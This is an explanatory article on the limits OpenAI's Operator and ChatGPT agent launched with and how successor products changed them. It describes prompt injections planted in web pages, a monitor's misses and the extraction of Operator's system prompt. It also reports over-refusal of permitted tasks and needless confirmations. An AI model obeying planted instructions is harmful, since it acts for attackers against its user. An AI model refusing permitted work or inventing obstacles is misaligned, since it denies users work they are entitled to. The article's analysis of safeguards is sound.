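# The launch limits on OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, and which were later relaxed

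## What were Operator and ChatGPT agent, and what limits did they launch with?

Operator and ChatGPT agent were OpenAI products that could use websites on a person's behalf, for example to order groceries or fill in a form. Both were agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking and typing, as well as answering in text. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 and replaced it with ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025.

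At launch, Operator and ChatGPT agent declined some tasks, asked for approval before certain steps, gave the browser back to the user for passwords and card details, and worked on some sites only while the user was watching. OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. Some of the rules in the products that came after them are looser, and others are tighter.

### How the agents worked

Operator ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent (CUA). OpenAI built it by combining the image understanding of GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it does. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop in which the system takes a screenshot of a browser and passes it to the model. The model reasons in text about what to do next, drawing on earlier screenshots and actions, and returns a mouse or keyboard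 action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing. The system carries out the action, and the loop repeats until the model determines that the task is complete or that it needs the user. The browser ran on a remote computer, but the user could take control of it at any point.

Working through the screen let CUA use websites that have no special interface for software, but it also made CUA unreliable. On WebArena, a benchmark that uses imitation shops, forums and similar sites, CUA completed 58.1% of tasks, compared with 78.2% for people. In OpenAI's own small trials, Operator put a grocery list into a to-do app ten times out of ten, but found a suitable townhouse on a property site only three times out of ten. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the product was a "research preview", open at first only to US subscribers to Pro, one of ChatGPT's paid plans.

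ChatGPT agent kept the visual browser and added other tools. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a text-based browser for simpler lookups, a terminal for running code, and "connectors", which linked services such as Gmail and GitHub to ChatGPT without the browser. A service linked this way was later called a connected app. The tools shared one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file from the web, work on it in the terminal and then view the result in the browser. At launch, connectors only supplied information. ChatGPT could summarise an inbox through one, but the user still had to log in through the browser before it could act on the site.

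ChatGPT agent was also open to more users than Operator. It went first to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, then to Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and users made the overall risk higher than Operator's, even with added safeguards.

### The four limits, and a pair of shoes

A refusal means the agent declines the whole task, even if the user wants it done. OpenAI gave the examples of banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as whether to hire a job applicant.

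A confirmation is narrower. The agent works on the task but asks the user for approval before taking a consequential action. Such an action changes something outside the conversation and may be hard to undo. The standard examples are submitting an order and sending an email.

In a takeover, the user operates the agent's browser directly, usually to type a password or card number. The system takes no screenshots during this time, so the agent does not see what the user enters. In watch mode, which applies on sensitive sites such as email and financial services, the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.

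Buying shoes can involve all four. The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with Operator, uses this purchase as its worked example. The user asks for a pair of running shoes. Operator searches, picks a pair and goes to the checkout page without asking, since none of these steps costs the user anything. If the site requires a login or a card number, Operator asks the user to take over. Once the order is ready, it should stop and ask whether to place it.

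Now suppose the user has also asked Operator to look up the right size in an old receipt in their webmail. Watch mode comes on in the mailbox, and the work halts if the user wanders off. And if the user wants Operator to move money out of a savings account first to cover the bill, it should decline, because that is a banking transaction. (The search, the checkout and the purchase are OpenAI's own example. The login, the mailbox and the savings account apply the rules of its launch post to the same errand.)

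### The policy behind the limits

OpenAI set these rules by considering the goals users might have, which it called tasks, and the steps the model might take toward them, which it called actions. It sorted both by how severely they could harm the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome.

The agent may take harmless steps, such as searching for shoes, without asking the user. It must ask before riskier ones, and OpenAI's examples are financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. The agent refuses tasks that OpenAI judged too risky even with the user's confirmation, such as buying or selling stocks.

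Buying the wrong shoes falls in the middle. It's annoying, and most shops will take them back. But when OpenAI tested Operator's mistakes, it counted an error as easy to reverse if the user could undo it within a few minutes, and returning a parcel takes longer. The agent therefore needs confirmation to buy shoes, though not to search for them.

The sorting is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI could revise it. OpenAI presented the limits on risky but lawful tasks as provisional, saying Operator would decline banking transactions "for now", in "this early stage". Those limits were the most open to relaxation, since they were there because the model was not yet reliable enough. The agent refuses requests to break the law because of what the user wants done, and a more accurate model would not change that reason.

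OpenAI tested confirmations across 20 categories of risky action but named only a few of them in the system card, so outsiders can't compare the full list with a later one to see what changed.

### Trained behaviour and product controls

The limits also differ in how they are enforced. Refusals and confirmations depend on the model's training, and OpenAI's launch documents describe no separate control that blocks an order until the user approves it. Trained behaviour can fail in individual cases. In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it and refused 94% of the high-risk tasks. The launch post accordingly says that Operator "should ask for approval" before a significant action, whereas it "requires close supervision" on sensitive sites.

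In watch mode, the product's software halts the run when the user goes idle or navigates away, whatever the model was about to do. OpenAI also blocked some websites, including many gambling sites, adult sites and sellers of drugs or guns. It ran a second model that monitored the screen and could pause the task.

Takeover relies partly on trained behaviour, because the model has to recognise a login page and ask the user to step in. The product then stops taking screenshots, which does not depend on the model's judgement.

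Product controls can also fail. The monitor is a machine-learning model and can miss things. Watch mode helps only if the system correctly identifies a site as sensitive, and even then a user who is active on the page may not be reading it. But these safeguards don't rely on the agent to notice its own mistakes.

### Where the risk comes from

OpenAI organised its safeguards around three parties that might be "misaligned", its term for working against a good outcome, on purpose or by accident. The first is the user, who may ask for something harmful, such as an order of regulated chemicals. OpenAI mainly addresses this risk with refusals, blocked sites, and automated and human review of how people use the product.

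The second is the model, which OpenAI ran without safeguards on 100 everyday requests. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of them were hard to undo or possibly serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The sample was small, and OpenAI chose the requests to resemble the use it expected, so the count is a rough guide at best. The errors still show why OpenAI wanted a person to check the model's work before anything became final.

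Finally, a website can contain a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted in a web page, email or file to make an agent follow someone other than its user. The attack is possible because the agent has to read the page to do its work, and the page can include sentences that look like instructions. On the shoe errand, this might be a product review with instructions for any AI reading it to open the user's mailbox and forward a message. An attacker can also hide the text from people by putting it in a page's metadata or in invisible elements.

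OpenAI tested Operator on 31 attack scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. With no safeguards, the model fell for 62% of them. Adding instructions to its prompt cut that to 47%, and the final model fell for 23%. The company reviewed the remaining failures and judged only one to be concerning, and the monitor caught it. In a separate test, the monitor missed one of 77 attempted attacks and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. These are good results against known attacks but little evidence of how Operator would handle new ones, and OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected attackers to invent them.

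Planted instructions posed a greater risk in ChatGPT agent than in Operator, because they could reach more tools at once. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a malicious comment on a restaurant page that could send the agent to a connected Gmail account for a password reset code. OpenAI therefore added further restrictions at launch, including turning off ChatGPT's memory and limiting what the terminal could fetch from the internet.

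OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists safeguards for each of three risks: harmful requests, the agent's own mistakes and prompt injections. Watch mode is listed for all three, and confirmations are listed for the last two. Loosening either safeguard therefore affects more than one risk, so evidence that the model makes fewer shopping mistakes would not be enough to justify it.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

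The products followed one another quickly.

- 23 January 2025: OpenAI releases Operator.
- 23 May 2025: A version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, replaces the GPT-4o-based model inside Operator. OpenAI (2025) kept the same layered safeguards and gave the new model extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse.
- 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent launches, and OpenAI gives the separate Operator site a few more weeks.
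- 29 September 2025: Instant Checkout, which OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), lets US users buy single items from Etsy sellers inside a chat.
- 21 October 2025: OpenAI launches Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. As the company explains in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), its agent mode works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to many sites.
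- 9 July 2026: In OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the company introduces ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across apps and files, and begins to wind down Atlas.
- 9 August 2026: This is the date OpenAI set for Atlas to stop working, in its notice OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The browser had lasted about ten months, as TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) pointed out.
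- By 5 September 2026: A copy of the ChatGPT agent help page from that day states that the product "is no longer available" and sends readers to ChatGPT Work.

The help page gives no date for the withdrawal. It is stamped "updated 22 days ago", which would put the last edit in mid-August if the stamp is accurate. OpenAI edits such pages in place, so older text below the withdrawal notice still explains how to start agent mode and lists watch mode among its safeguards. That text is evidence of how the product used to work, but not of which rules applied in September 2026. If a newer page leaves out a limit, that alone does not prove that OpenAI dropped it.

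With this much turnover, a limit could change in practice without OpenAI rewriting the rule. The shoes are a fair example because "best running shoes under $100" is one of the queries OpenAI used to introduce Instant Checkout. In Instant Checkout, the shopper taps "Buy", confirms the order, shipping and payment details, and can pay with a card already on file. No agent fills in a checkout page, and the user has no browser to take over. By contrast, ChatGPT Work uses a remote "cloud browser" for web tasks. It could find the shoes in stock at a nearby shop, but it could not sign in or pay at launch, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

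The launches of Instant Checkout and the cloud browser did not change Operator's own rule. Instant Checkout required less of the buyer than Operator had, and the cloud browser did less on the buyer's behalf. Calling a limit "relaxed" therefore often means that a successor product had a looser rule, and the comparison is fair only where both products did the same job.

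## Which tasks did the agents refuse, and are they still refused?

Operator and ChatGPT agent refused bank transfers, gambling, purchases of illicit goods and some decisions about other people, such as whom to hire. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November 2026, still forbid gambling and illicit purchases on all of the company's services.

It is unclear whether the agent still refuses bank transfers and share trading. Neither the usage policies nor the help page for ChatGPT Work's cloud browser lists them as tasks the agent will decline. Both documents instead describe a person reviewing or confirming financial transactions. That would be a looser rule than Operator's if OpenAI applies it to transfers and trades.

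### Harmful tasks and costly mistakes

Some tasks do harm even if the agent carries them out perfectly. The Operator system card includes an example in which a user asks Operator to order two chemicals to a home address "for personal research purposes". Operator replies that it can't help with "transactions involving regulated substances".

Operator also refused some lawful tasks because of the danger that it would get them wrong. These were banking transactions, stock trades and high-stakes decisions such as whether to hire an applicant. OpenAI's example of a severe mistake was sending a large sum to the wrong party. The journalist Keegan, in *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer*, shortened this to a ban on "banking or job applications", but OpenAI's wording covered the employer's decision, not a job-seeker's application.

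The "early stage" caveat applied only to these lawful tasks and appears in the part of the card about the model's mistakes. OpenAI covered illicit requests in a separate part, on harmful requests from users, and did not suggest that it would ever allow illicit requests.

Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model received before the user's first message, had a rule against tasks involving several goods and pastimes that are legal for adults but regulated. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, extracted a copy of the prompt within days of the launch, and *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes parts of it. Under the heading "Allowed tasks", the model had to refuse anything that could cause or facilitate harm, such as theft, fraud or invasion of privacy. The next sentence reads: "Refuse to complete tasks related to lyrics, alcohol, cigarettes, controlled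 substances, weapons, or gambling."

Under that wording, Operator could not add a bottle of wine to an adult's grocery order. Ordering the wrong wine is no harder to fix than ordering the wrong shoes, so the consequences of mistakes can't explain the rule. Willison guessed that lyrics, the odd item on the list, were there because OpenAI wanted to avoid a fight with a litigious music industry. If so, that refusal protected OpenAI more than the user.

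The passage doesn't mention banks, stocks or hiring. OpenAI attributed the refusals in those areas to the model's training, so a later prompt that didn't mention them would not show that the refusals had ended.

Besides training the model to refuse some tasks, OpenAI set rules for users. Keegan reported that the guidance at launch barred people from using Operator for high-stakes decisions that might affect their safety or well-being, for automated stock trading, and for political campaigning or lobbying. Unlike a refusal, a rule for users can allow a task on condition that a person checks the result.

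### What changed with ChatGPT agent

OpenAI kept most of these refusals in July 2025. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, it ruled out online research into personal data that people expect to stay private, transactions in regulated goods, gambling, and some financial activities "with elevated consequences", such as account transfers. It wrote in the launch post that it had trained the agent to refuse "high-risk tasks such as bank transfers".

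OpenAI's wording on high-stakes decisions became narrower. Operator was supposed to decline them in general, including decisions on job applications. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described decisions about housing, employment or credit that relied on "highly sensitive personal data". OpenAI did not explain the difference, and the newer wording may describe only what the company tested. Read literally, it does not cover a hiring decision based on an ordinary CV.

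The card's examples no longer included stocks, but the rules for users did. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), updated on the day of the launch, told people not to automate "stock trading or other investment transactions". It also told them not to automate decisions "without human involvement" in areas such as credit, employment, housing, education and insurance. Those decisions were therefore acceptable if a person took part, but the rule on trading had no such exception.

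OpenAI gave fewer signs in July that the refusals were temporary. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it might revisit watch mode, the terminal limits and the decision to switch off memory, but it didn't write this about the refusals. Sherwood News, however, reported that the agent refused banking tasks "for now". It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would caution his family against "high-stakes uses" until the company had studied the agent in real-world use.

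### How reliably did the agents refuse?

Operator's 94% refusal rate on risky but lawful tasks came from requests generated for the test, not from real users. Operator also refused 97% of requests in each of two sets, on illicit activities and regulated goods, and every request to search for sensitive personal data. In some of these cases the harmful request came partway through a conversation, which is closer to how a user might try to get around a refusal.

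A model can do well on such tests by declining almost everything, so OpenAI also measured over-refusal, or how often a model declines requests it should accept. Operator accepted 55% of these requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI acknowledged the gap and explained that it had "tuned the refusals to be especially cautious" for the initial release. But it had developed the test set for ChatGPT, so the result is a poor guide to how often Operator refused tasks such as booking a table.

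The extra caution seems to have helped with harder cases. Operator and GPT-4o both avoided unsafe answers every time on OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests. On a more difficult set, Operator avoided them 92% of the time and GPT-4o 80%, but Operator did worse in one category, sexual exploitation, with 70% to GPT-4o's 77%.

When Operator moved to o3 in May 2025, OpenAI again listed banking transactions and high-stakes decisions as tasks it trained the model to refuse. The new model refused every test request involving illicit activities or regulated goods. Over-refusals fell from 30% to 13%. (The 30% for the earlier model doesn't match the 45% from January, so the two figures presumably come from different test sets. The later one appears in a table on tasks that involve taking actions.)

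The o3 version of Operator refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. OpenAI had only made the model better at applying the same limit, so a user whose harmless task Operator declined in February and completed in June might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had relaxed the limit.

ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, less often than either version of Operator. In July, OpenAI reported that the first Operator model refused 92% of these tasks, the o3 version 98%, and ChatGPT agent 89%. ChatGPT agent therefore failed to refuse them more than five times as often as the o3 version.

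This is evidence that the agent complied less reliably with a rule that had not changed. OpenAI described the test as measuring whether the agent "correctly refuses", so it counted each of those 11 as a failure. OpenAI also told users in its launch post, published the same day, that the agent would refuse bank transfers.

OpenAI did not explain the drop or say how many requests were in the test. If there were 100, chance could easily explain the gap between 89% and 92%, but less easily the gap between 89% and 98%. Failing to refuse a request also did not mean the agent would complete a transfer. The user would still have had to log the agent in to the bank, and OpenAI had separately trained the agent to ask before completing a financial transaction.

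ChatGPT agent did better on tasks OpenAI classed as harmful or disallowed. It refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, and 98.5% of privacy-invasive ones. It also passed all ten manual tests on high-stakes decisions based on sensitive data, but a model that wrongly agreed one time in ten would still pass all ten about a third of the time.

OpenAI gave no over-refusal rate alongside these figures. In a test of social bias, ChatGPT agent declined some multiple-choice questions that it had enough information to answer, which suggests that over-refusal persisted.

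### Blocked websites

For some tasks, OpenAI blocked access itself rather than relying on the model to refuse. It blocked gambling and other prohibited sites in Operator, and it kept a blocklist for ChatGPT agent that covered connected apps as well as the browser. According to the help page, OpenAI would not let a task proceed with a restricted source. Companies could also ask OpenAI to block more sites for their staff, from a single address to a domain and all its subdomains.

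A blocklist suits gambling better than bank transfers, because few people visit an online casino for any purpose but gambling, while a user might only want the agent to check a bank balance. OpenAI let ChatGPT agent work inside a bank account under the user's supervision, so the model itself had to identify which tasks to refuse there.

ChatGPT Work gives users more control over which sites the agent visits. By default, the user must approve each new website before the cloud browser opens it. Users can also let ChatGPT approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. They can allow or block individual sites too. The help page doesn't mention a list of sites that OpenAI blocks for everyone, but that is weak evidence that the company dropped its list.

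### Where each refusal stood in late 2026

In the table below, "not named" means that neither the 2026 usage policies nor the cloud browser's help page has a specific rule for the task.

| Task | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and account transfers | Refused | Refused | Not named; the cloud browser asks before payments and other financial commitments |
| Buying or selling stocks | Refused | OpenAI told users not to automate it | Not named; high-stakes financial transactions need human review |
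| High-stakes decisions, such as hiring | Refused | Refused if based on highly sensitive personal data | Need human review |
| Real-money gambling | Refused | Refused | Forbidden |
| Illicit goods | Refused | Refused | Forbidden |
| Research into private personal data | Refused | Refused | Forbidden without the person's authorisation |
| Alcohol and cigarettes | Refused, according to the extracted prompt | Not named, though OpenAI ruled out regulated goods | Forbidden for minors |
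| Song lyrics | Refused, according to the extracted prompt | Not named | Not named |

The rules against harmful tasks have lasted. OpenAI forbids gambling, illicit goods and the procurement of weapons even if a person reviews each step, although it may grant approved partners exceptions to some of its policies. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), in a copy hosted outside OpenAI's main domain, similarly bar merchants from listing gambling and pornography in ChatGPT's shopping features, which leaves the model with less to refuse.

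Alcohol and cigarettes may be an exception, because OpenAI's 2026 usage policies forbid promoting or facilitating age-restricted goods to minors but have no general ban for adults. Operator's prompt didn't distinguish between minors and adults, even though OpenAI required users of its agents to be at least 18. The policies also forbid attempts to infringe intellectual property but don't mention lyrics. OpenAI could still be training or prompting its models to refuse any of these requests.

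The cloud browser can work on websites where the user has signed in. OpenAI designed it to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial commitment, "such as confirming a booking or making a payment". A bank transfer fits that description. If the rule covers transfers, OpenAI's agent now makes them with the user's approval instead of refusing them.

But the same page says that "ChatGPT may restrict an action", without naming any, which would also be consistent with a refusal to make transfers. None of the page's examples involves moving money between accounts. The closest are comparing plans in a utility account and reconciling invoices in accounting software.

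The missing list of refusals is weak evidence that a task was allowed, as political campaigning shows. OpenAI's guidance for Operator barred campaigning in January 2025, and its guidance for ChatGPT agent in July didn't mention it. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbade campaigning and lobbying by November 2025 at the latest, according to a copy printed that month, and the 2026 policies also forbid them.

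OpenAI's advice to other companies points more clearly towards confirmation. A June 2026 copy of *Computer use*, its guide for developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models, sorts risky actions by how much the user should be involved. At the strictest level, the user has to take over, for example to complete the final step of changing a password. "Confirming financial transactions" is one level down, among the actions an agent may take once the user agrees. None of the levels includes financial tasks that the agent should decline altogether.

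In an October copy of the guide, OpenAI still told developers to keep users in control of purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse, and again listed no tasks that agents should refuse. The guide covers when other companies' products should ask permission, so it isn't the obvious place to list refusals. Still, a developer could follow it and build an agent that makes a bank transfer with the user's approval, if the model complied, even though OpenAI trained Operator to decline the same request.

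OpenAI was more restrictive when it let people link their bank accounts to ChatGPT. It justified the feature by saying that more than 200 million people a month were asking about matters such as budgeting and investment. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said ChatGPT would not be able to see full account numbers or "make any changes to your accounts". ChatGPT can therefore help someone plan to buy a house but can't use the link to transfer the deposit. This limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it applies only to the link and doesn't determine what ChatGPT Work would do in a browser signed in to the same bank.

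The clearest change on trading and high-stakes decisions is in the rules for users. In the November 2025 copy of the policies, OpenAI forbade the automation of "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". In the 2026 version, it replaced "decisions" with "actions" and specified that actions include decisions, transactions and submissions. The sensitive areas include finance and credit, employment, housing, insurance, and legal and medical matters. The new wording is stricter because it covers an agent that carries out a trade as well as one that decides on it.

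The 2026 policies are looser than the rules for the early agents. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse stock purchases even if the user had checked every detail, and it told users of ChatGPT agent not to automate trading at all. The 2026 policies allow a high-stakes trade as long as a person reviews it. The same applies to hiring, so a manager who has an agent assess an application and then checks the assessment seems to be within the rules. The model may still refuse, because the policies govern users and OpenAI can train a model to decline tasks that the policies allow.

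On 29 October 2025, eight days after launching the Atlas browser, OpenAI adopted a single set of usage policies for all its products. People using the agent in Atlas therefore had to keep a human involved in high-stakes decisions, but that rule doesn't show whether the agent itself would have refused a bank transfer.

OpenAI gave little explanation for these changes. In the changelog entry for 21 October 2026, it wrote that it had "clarified" the "requirements for high-stakes uses", but gave no reason for the new wording. The rule comes under a general principle that "People should be able to make decisions about their lives and their communities". In the introduction to the policies, OpenAI says it updates its rules "to ensure they are not overly restrictive or to better protect our users", which could justify either loosening or tightening them. The changelog does not mention the "early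 stage" that OpenAI cited when it first refused banking transactions.

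## When did the agents have to ask first, and how did that change?

Operator had to ask the user before the last step of any task that would change something outside the conversation, such as placing an order, sending an email, deleting a file or booking an appointment. It could take the earlier steps without asking. ChatGPT agent launched with much the same rule. In November 2026, OpenAI still promised that the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work would ask before confirming a booking or making a payment.

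OpenAI relaxed the confirmation requirements in other areas. At launch, ChatGPT agent could only read from connected apps. ChatGPT can now make changes in many of them, and by default it makes low-risk changes without asking. Developers who build agents on OpenAI's models can write their own confirmation rules. An automatic reviewer can now approve some requests that the user used to have to approve.

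### The rule at launch

The fullest wording of the rule comes from the system prompt that Rehberger extracted in January 2025. Its "Confirmations" passage, which Willison published, required the model to get "final confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects". The examples were purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files, and the list ended with "etc." OpenAI also told the model, "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps."

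This was broader than OpenAI's public examples, which were financial transactions, emails and deleted calendar events. Under the prompt, Operator had to ask before it moved a file between folders, even though the user could move it straight back. Willison commented that Operator asks for confirmation "a lot".

Asking only at the end means fewer questions and gives the user something finished to look at. But the user's one "yes" covers every choice the agent has made. On the shoe errand, a shopper who glances at the price and approves the order has also approved the size, the colour, the seller and the delivery address.

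An intermediate step can also have effects of its own, since a web form may send what the agent types before anyone presses "submit". OpenAI raised a similar worry in the system card for ChatGPT agent, that the agent might fill in an online form with personal information the user hadn't expected to share. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks where this was likely, and it passed all eight.

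How much a confirmation helps depends on what it shows. OpenAI's Operator system card gives two examples. In one, Operator has drafted an email asking for a password reset. It names the recipient and asks whether to send the message, so a user who reads the question would spot a wrong address. In the other, Operator has selected all the emails under a Gmail label and asks whether to delete them. The question would read the same if it had selected the wrong emails, so the user would have to look at the screen to check.

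Operator also had to ask before following instructions it found in an email or on a website. This rule is in a separate part of the prompt, on "safe browsing", and guards against planted instructions more than against the agent's own mistakes. In OpenAI's example, Operator opens a mailbox and finds an email, apparently from the user, with a request to fill in a survey. Operator reports the email and asks whether to open the link. OpenAI called such safeguards "speed bumps for potential attackers". An attack can still continue if the user says yes without thinking.

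### How many mistakes did confirmations prevent?

OpenAI begins its case for confirmations with the 13 errors that Operator made on 100 everyday requests without safeguards. Eight were easy to reverse. In the five serious ones, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, ordered a wrong item in a food delivery, and twice removed the labels from a batch of emails.

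OpenAI then wrote that confirmations "reduced the risk by approximately 90%". If that figure is accurate, about 1.3 errors per 100 tasks would remain, 0.5 of them serious. Someone who gave Operator one task a day would go from a serious error about every three weeks to one every six or seven months.

OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at 90%, or what it meant by "risk". The calculation above treats risk as a count of errors and assumes that confirmations prevent serious errors as often as trivial ones. If OpenAI weighted errors by severity, the result could differ.

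The calculation also depends on the user. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user then notices that something is wrong. The errors that remain are therefore:

errors × (1 − share of cases in which the agent asks × share of errors the user catches when asked)

In a separate test, described below, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. For a 90% reduction, users would then have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked to confirm. That is a lot to expect of someone who delegated a task so they could think about something else. The 92% and 90% figures are close enough to suggest that OpenAI counted nearly every confirmation as a mistake averted, though it didn't say so.

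The benefit shrinks quickly if users are less careful. If they caught three in four errors, about 1.6 of the five serious errors would get through. If they caught half, 2.7 would get through, and confirmations would cut the risk by 46%.

The starting error rate is also uncertain, because five serious errors in 100 tasks is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. That range doesn't account for OpenAI having chosen the tasks. Even if the 90% reduction is right, the remaining rate could be anywhere from one serious error in 500 tasks to one in 90.

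### How often did the agents ask?

The 92% is recall, meaning how often Operator asked for confirmation when it was needed. OpenAI measured it on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, with the safeguards in place. If every task counted equally, Operator went ahead without asking on about 49 of them.

In July 2025, OpenAI reported 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, compared with 90.8% for the original Operator model and 92.1% for the o3 version. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent's figure was too low because "a large fraction of the failures are false negatives", which presumably means that the agent had asked but the test didn't record it. OpenAI didn't say how large the fraction was, but if it was half, the true rate would be about 95.5%. The warning appears only beside ChatGPT agent's result, so it's unclear whether the Operator figures were also too low.

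OpenAI also reported separate results for actions it considered critical. ChatGPT agent asked every time before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. OpenAI didn't give the number of trials, but if each was pass or fail, a score of 99.9% requires well over 600. Most of the agent's lapses were therefore probably on less critical actions.

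The result for financial transactions also matters for refusals, because if the agent reliably asks for confirmation, the user has a chance to stop a transfer that the agent should have refused.

OpenAI introduced what it called an improved version of the test with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model it released in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results for that model and two earlier ones.

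| Date of test | Model | General recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 90.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2025 | Operator (o3) | 92.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
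| March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The test changed, so the rise from 91% to 94% does not show that the agents got better at asking. In the March 2026 test, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.2. The figures do indicate that OpenAI's models almost always asked before payments and important messages, and failed to ask in 5% to 10% of other cases.

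Recall doesn't penalise needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI gave no matching figure for how often its agents asked when they didn't need to. It did begin to track the problem in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but that doesn't show how often a browsing agent asks needlessly. The GPT-5.4 card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI checks for in those conversations, and says earlier research found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

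### Developers could write their own rules

Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its models. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.4 to follow two policies given as written instructions. OpenAI sets one for high-risk actions across its whole platform, and the developer of a product built on the model sets the other.

The arrangement relies on what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, in which the model gives OpenAI's instructions priority over a developer's, and a developer's over a user's. A developer could let an agent that tidies up spreadsheets edit cells without asking, or have one that works with patient records ask before every change. In principle, developers couldn't switch off a confirmation that OpenAI requires for a high-risk action, although the card doesn't list those actions.

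From March 2026, OpenAI let developers set their own confirmation rules, within limits. It advertised this as a feature in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, telling developers they could adjust the model's safety behaviour to suit "different levels of risk tolerance".

Operator's system prompt had already contained a written policy in January 2025, but OpenAI now trained the model to follow whichever policy it received. OpenAI said one advantage was speed, because it could correct the platform policy without retraining the model. It could also loosen the policy that way. From then on, OpenAI could change when ChatGPT asks first without releasing a new model or system card, which makes the rule harder for outsiders to track.

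OpenAI wrote that the same method would let ordinary users customise the policy, for example by making it stricter in some areas, but it did not offer this in March.

Companies that use ChatGPT got a similar choice for "workspace agents", which employees can build for a recurring job and share with colleagues. By default, these agents need a person's approval before they change anything in a connected app. But according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the agent's author has "flexibility" to configure when it asks. A colleague who runs a shared agent might never be asked for approval, because the author decided in advance that it wasn't needed.

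### Connected apps went from reading to acting

While connected apps were read-only, OpenAI had ChatGPT agent make any changes on the service's own website, so the browser's confirmations applied to them.

By spring 2026, ChatGPT could make changes through the apps themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list new actions in March for Google Drive, Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox, including writing as well as reading where the app supported it. In April, OpenAI let ChatGPT send email from a shared Outlook mailbox and delete events from a shared calendar. In June, it added actions in Slack, such as uploading a file or joining a channel.

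OpenAI's original examples of actions that needed confirmation included sending email and deleting calendar events. ChatGPT could now do both without opening a browser, so the protection came from the settings for the app.

OpenAI initially kept many of the new actions off for its larger customers. For instance, an administrator had to switch on the new Google Drive actions in an Enterprise or Edu workspace. Those actions were on by default in Business workspaces, according to a 22 July 2026 copy of *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of OpenAI's guide for administrators. Administrators could also let an app read but not write, or choose its permitted actions one by one.

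On 8 June 2026, OpenAI gave administrators a setting called "App permissions", which controls when ChatGPT asks before it uses an app. The options included "Always ask", "Any changes" and the default, "Important actions". Under the default, ChatGPT reads from apps without asking, but asks before an action that would be hard to reverse, might reveal sensitive information or could matter outside the conversation. The July guide lists a fourth option, "Never ask", for some workspaces and apps.

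A 1 September copy of OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* uses new names for the levels. OpenAI didn't publish a list matching the old names to the new ones, so the table below pairs the levels by what they appear to do.

| June and July 2026 | September 2026 | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Always ask | Asks before reading or changing anything |
| Any changes | Allow read actions | Reads freely, and asks before any change |
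| Important actions (default) | Allow low-risk actions (default unless another setting overrides it) | Makes low-risk changes without asking; may ask about riskier ones or decline them |
| Never ask | Allow all actions | Makes any supported change without asking |

The names now describe what ChatGPT may do instead of when it will ask. The promise at the default level also became a little weaker. In June, ChatGPT was "asking before" important actions. In September, higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied".

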